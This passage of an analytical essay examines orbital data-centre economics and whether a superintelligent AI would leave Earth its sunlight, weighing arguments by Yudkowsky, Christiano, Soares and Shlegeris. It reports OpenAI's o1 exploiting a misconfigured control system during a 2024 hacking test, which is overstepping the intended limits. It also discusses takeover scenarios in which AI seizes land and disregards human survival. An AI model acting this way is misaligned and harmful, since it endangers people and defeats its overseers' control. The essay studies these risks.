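In orbit, solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time. At 20% efficiency they would produce about 270 watts per square metre, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need less than 4 square kilometres of panels, compared with 100 on the ground. It would also need about 1 square kilometre of radiators, since there is no air or water to carry the heat away. At an optimistic 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the whole installation would weigh 10,000 tonnes.

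| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20 billion |
| $200 | $2 billion |

The panels for an equivalent solar farm on the ground would cost about $4 billion at the price used earlier. At a launch price of $2,000 per kilogram, moving to orbit would not save money on electricity. At $200 it might, if satellites were cheap to build and ran for years without repairs. When Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, it similarly expected orbital computing to become roughly competitive with the energy costs of data centres on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s.

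Orbital data-centre projects were still tiny in early 2026. The American start-up Starcloud had launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip that draws up to 700 watts. Nearly 80 million such chips would use as much power as the world's data centres did in 2025. A Chinese group had launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing network of 2,800, and Google intended to launch two prototypes by early 2027. SpaceX had asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, but the application doesn't show that it could deploy that many.

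Moving all the data centres of 2025 into orbit would mean launching about 550,000 tonnes. At the current launch rate of a few thousand tonnes a year, that would take more than a century. Launch capacity could grow very fast, especially if robots built the rockets, but for at least the next several years nearly all new AI infrastructure will need sites on the ground. The chip factories and mines that supply any satellites will also be on Earth, and an enclave could be in their way too.

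### Less than half a billionth of the Sun's light

If industry moves off the Earth and AI systems end up collecting most of the Sun's energy, the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be a small part of the total. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that AI systems still would not leave the Earth that sunlight.

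He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The Sun shines in all directions, so the share of its light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as the Earth's orbit:

share = πr² ÷ 4πd² = 6,370² ÷ (4 × 149,600,000²) = 0.00000000045

Here r is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, both in kilometres. The result is a little under half a billionth. Shulman's figure of about 2 billion comes from this fraction.

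Yudkowsky compares the gap to a gift of $77 from Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who was worth about $170 billion, because $77 is the same share of that fortune. Arnault could spare $77, but this does not mean he will send it to anyone who asks.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Earth receives about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If computers were as efficient as brains, that sunlight would power roughly a million times as many minds as there are people. An AI that wanted only to maximize the amount of thinking would want those additional minds, however much energy it had elsewhere. It would weigh them against what else it could do with the same sunlight.

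An easygoing AI might not bother with the last half-billionth. Yudkowsky thinks companies are unlikely to end up with AIs like that, because training them to solve hard problems rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a hacking test in 2024, the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of that computer and read out the answer. This is decent evidence that training can produce persistence on a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources once the task was finished.

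### Reasons an AI might leave the light alone

An AI might spare the Earth's surface even if it cared about people only very slightly. If it gave their survival a billionth of the weight it gave everything else it wanted, keeping the Earth lit would be worth more to it than the energy it could get from that sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Humans have some concern for weaker creatures, and AI systems learn from what humans write, so it does not seem far-fetched that an AI would have some too.

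Soares argues that an AI might care about something that only resembles human welfare. *AI 2027* illustrates this well with Consensus-1, an AI that scans its victims' brains for later study or revival, stores the genomes of plants and animals, and breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. It evidently values something about people, but can get that without leaving them any land. For slight concern to protect an enclave, the AI would have to care about the people already there and about what they want.

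An AI economy might also spare the surface through trade, if people offered labour, knowledge or legal title in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would have to want what people offer and be unable to get it for less elsewhere. He compares the attempt to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. The argument that comparative advantage would protect wages has the same weakness. Trade works better while people can still inflict losses on an AI that seizes what it wants, as in the conflict models, but an AI that could enclose the Sun would probably have little to fear from them.

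Uncertainty could give an AI a stronger reason to spare people. It might be unsure whether its makers were testing it in a simulation, or whether it would one day meet a more powerful civilisation that judged it by how it had treated humans. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that sparing people will earn it an extra 0.1% of its resources. The expected gain is a billionth of its resources, about twice what it would give up by leaving the gap. If the chance were one in ten million, sparing them would be a small net loss. Nobody can estimate such chances well, and the AI could imagine equally remote reasons to do the opposite. It might also worry that surviving humans would build a rival.

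AI systems might prefer places other than the Earth. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's. Asteroid metal doesn't have to be lifted out of a deep gravity well, and machines in space avoid rain and rust. An AI that wanted only what those places had would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. But a collector around the Sun would shade the Earth unless its builders left a gap for sunlight, so even an AI with no interest in the Earth's surface could end life on it by accident.

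Yudkowsky's essay mostly addresses the arguments from trade and from easygoing AIs. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, commented that many people who expect AIs to spare humanity have other reasons for thinking so, which the essay barely addresses. That criticism seems fair. The arithmetic shows that AIs would give up something by sparing the Earth, but so little that a very small reason to spare it would be enough.

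### Why the Earth would come first

Sparing the Earth would mean giving up that little only once collectors surround the whole Sun. An AI economy has to start on the Earth, where the mines, factories and rockets already are. In *AI 2027*, the robots concentrate on the manufacturing needed for space exploration, and they take land on the Earth to do it.

The table shows what share of its sunlight an AI economy would give up if it took none of the Earth's. The last column assumes that the amount it collects in space doubles every year, starting when that amount equals the Earth's.

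| Sunlight collected in space | Share given up | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | Not yet started |
| As much as the Earth receives | Half | 0 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 million times as much | 0.0001% | 20 |
| All the rest of the Sun's light | 0.000000045% | 31 |

An AI that compared people's survival with its current supply, and gave their survival a weight of one in a million, would therefore leave the Earth alone only after about 20 years. Until then, people would need some other protection, such as a treaty, control over the AI or a high cost of taking their land.

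A more patient AI could use part of the Earth, leave people the rest and grow a little more slowly. If people held half of the usable surface, taking it would at most double what the AI had to build with, which would save it about one doubling time. Suppose that is a year. The Sun should shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so an AI that started a year later would miss about a five-billionth of all the light it could ever collect, even less than it would lose because of the gap.

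An AI with rivals could not wait so easily, because a rival that took the land might be twice its size a year later. Consensus-1 had no rival left by 2030, so if it had cared about people even slightly, it could have waited and lost almost nothing.
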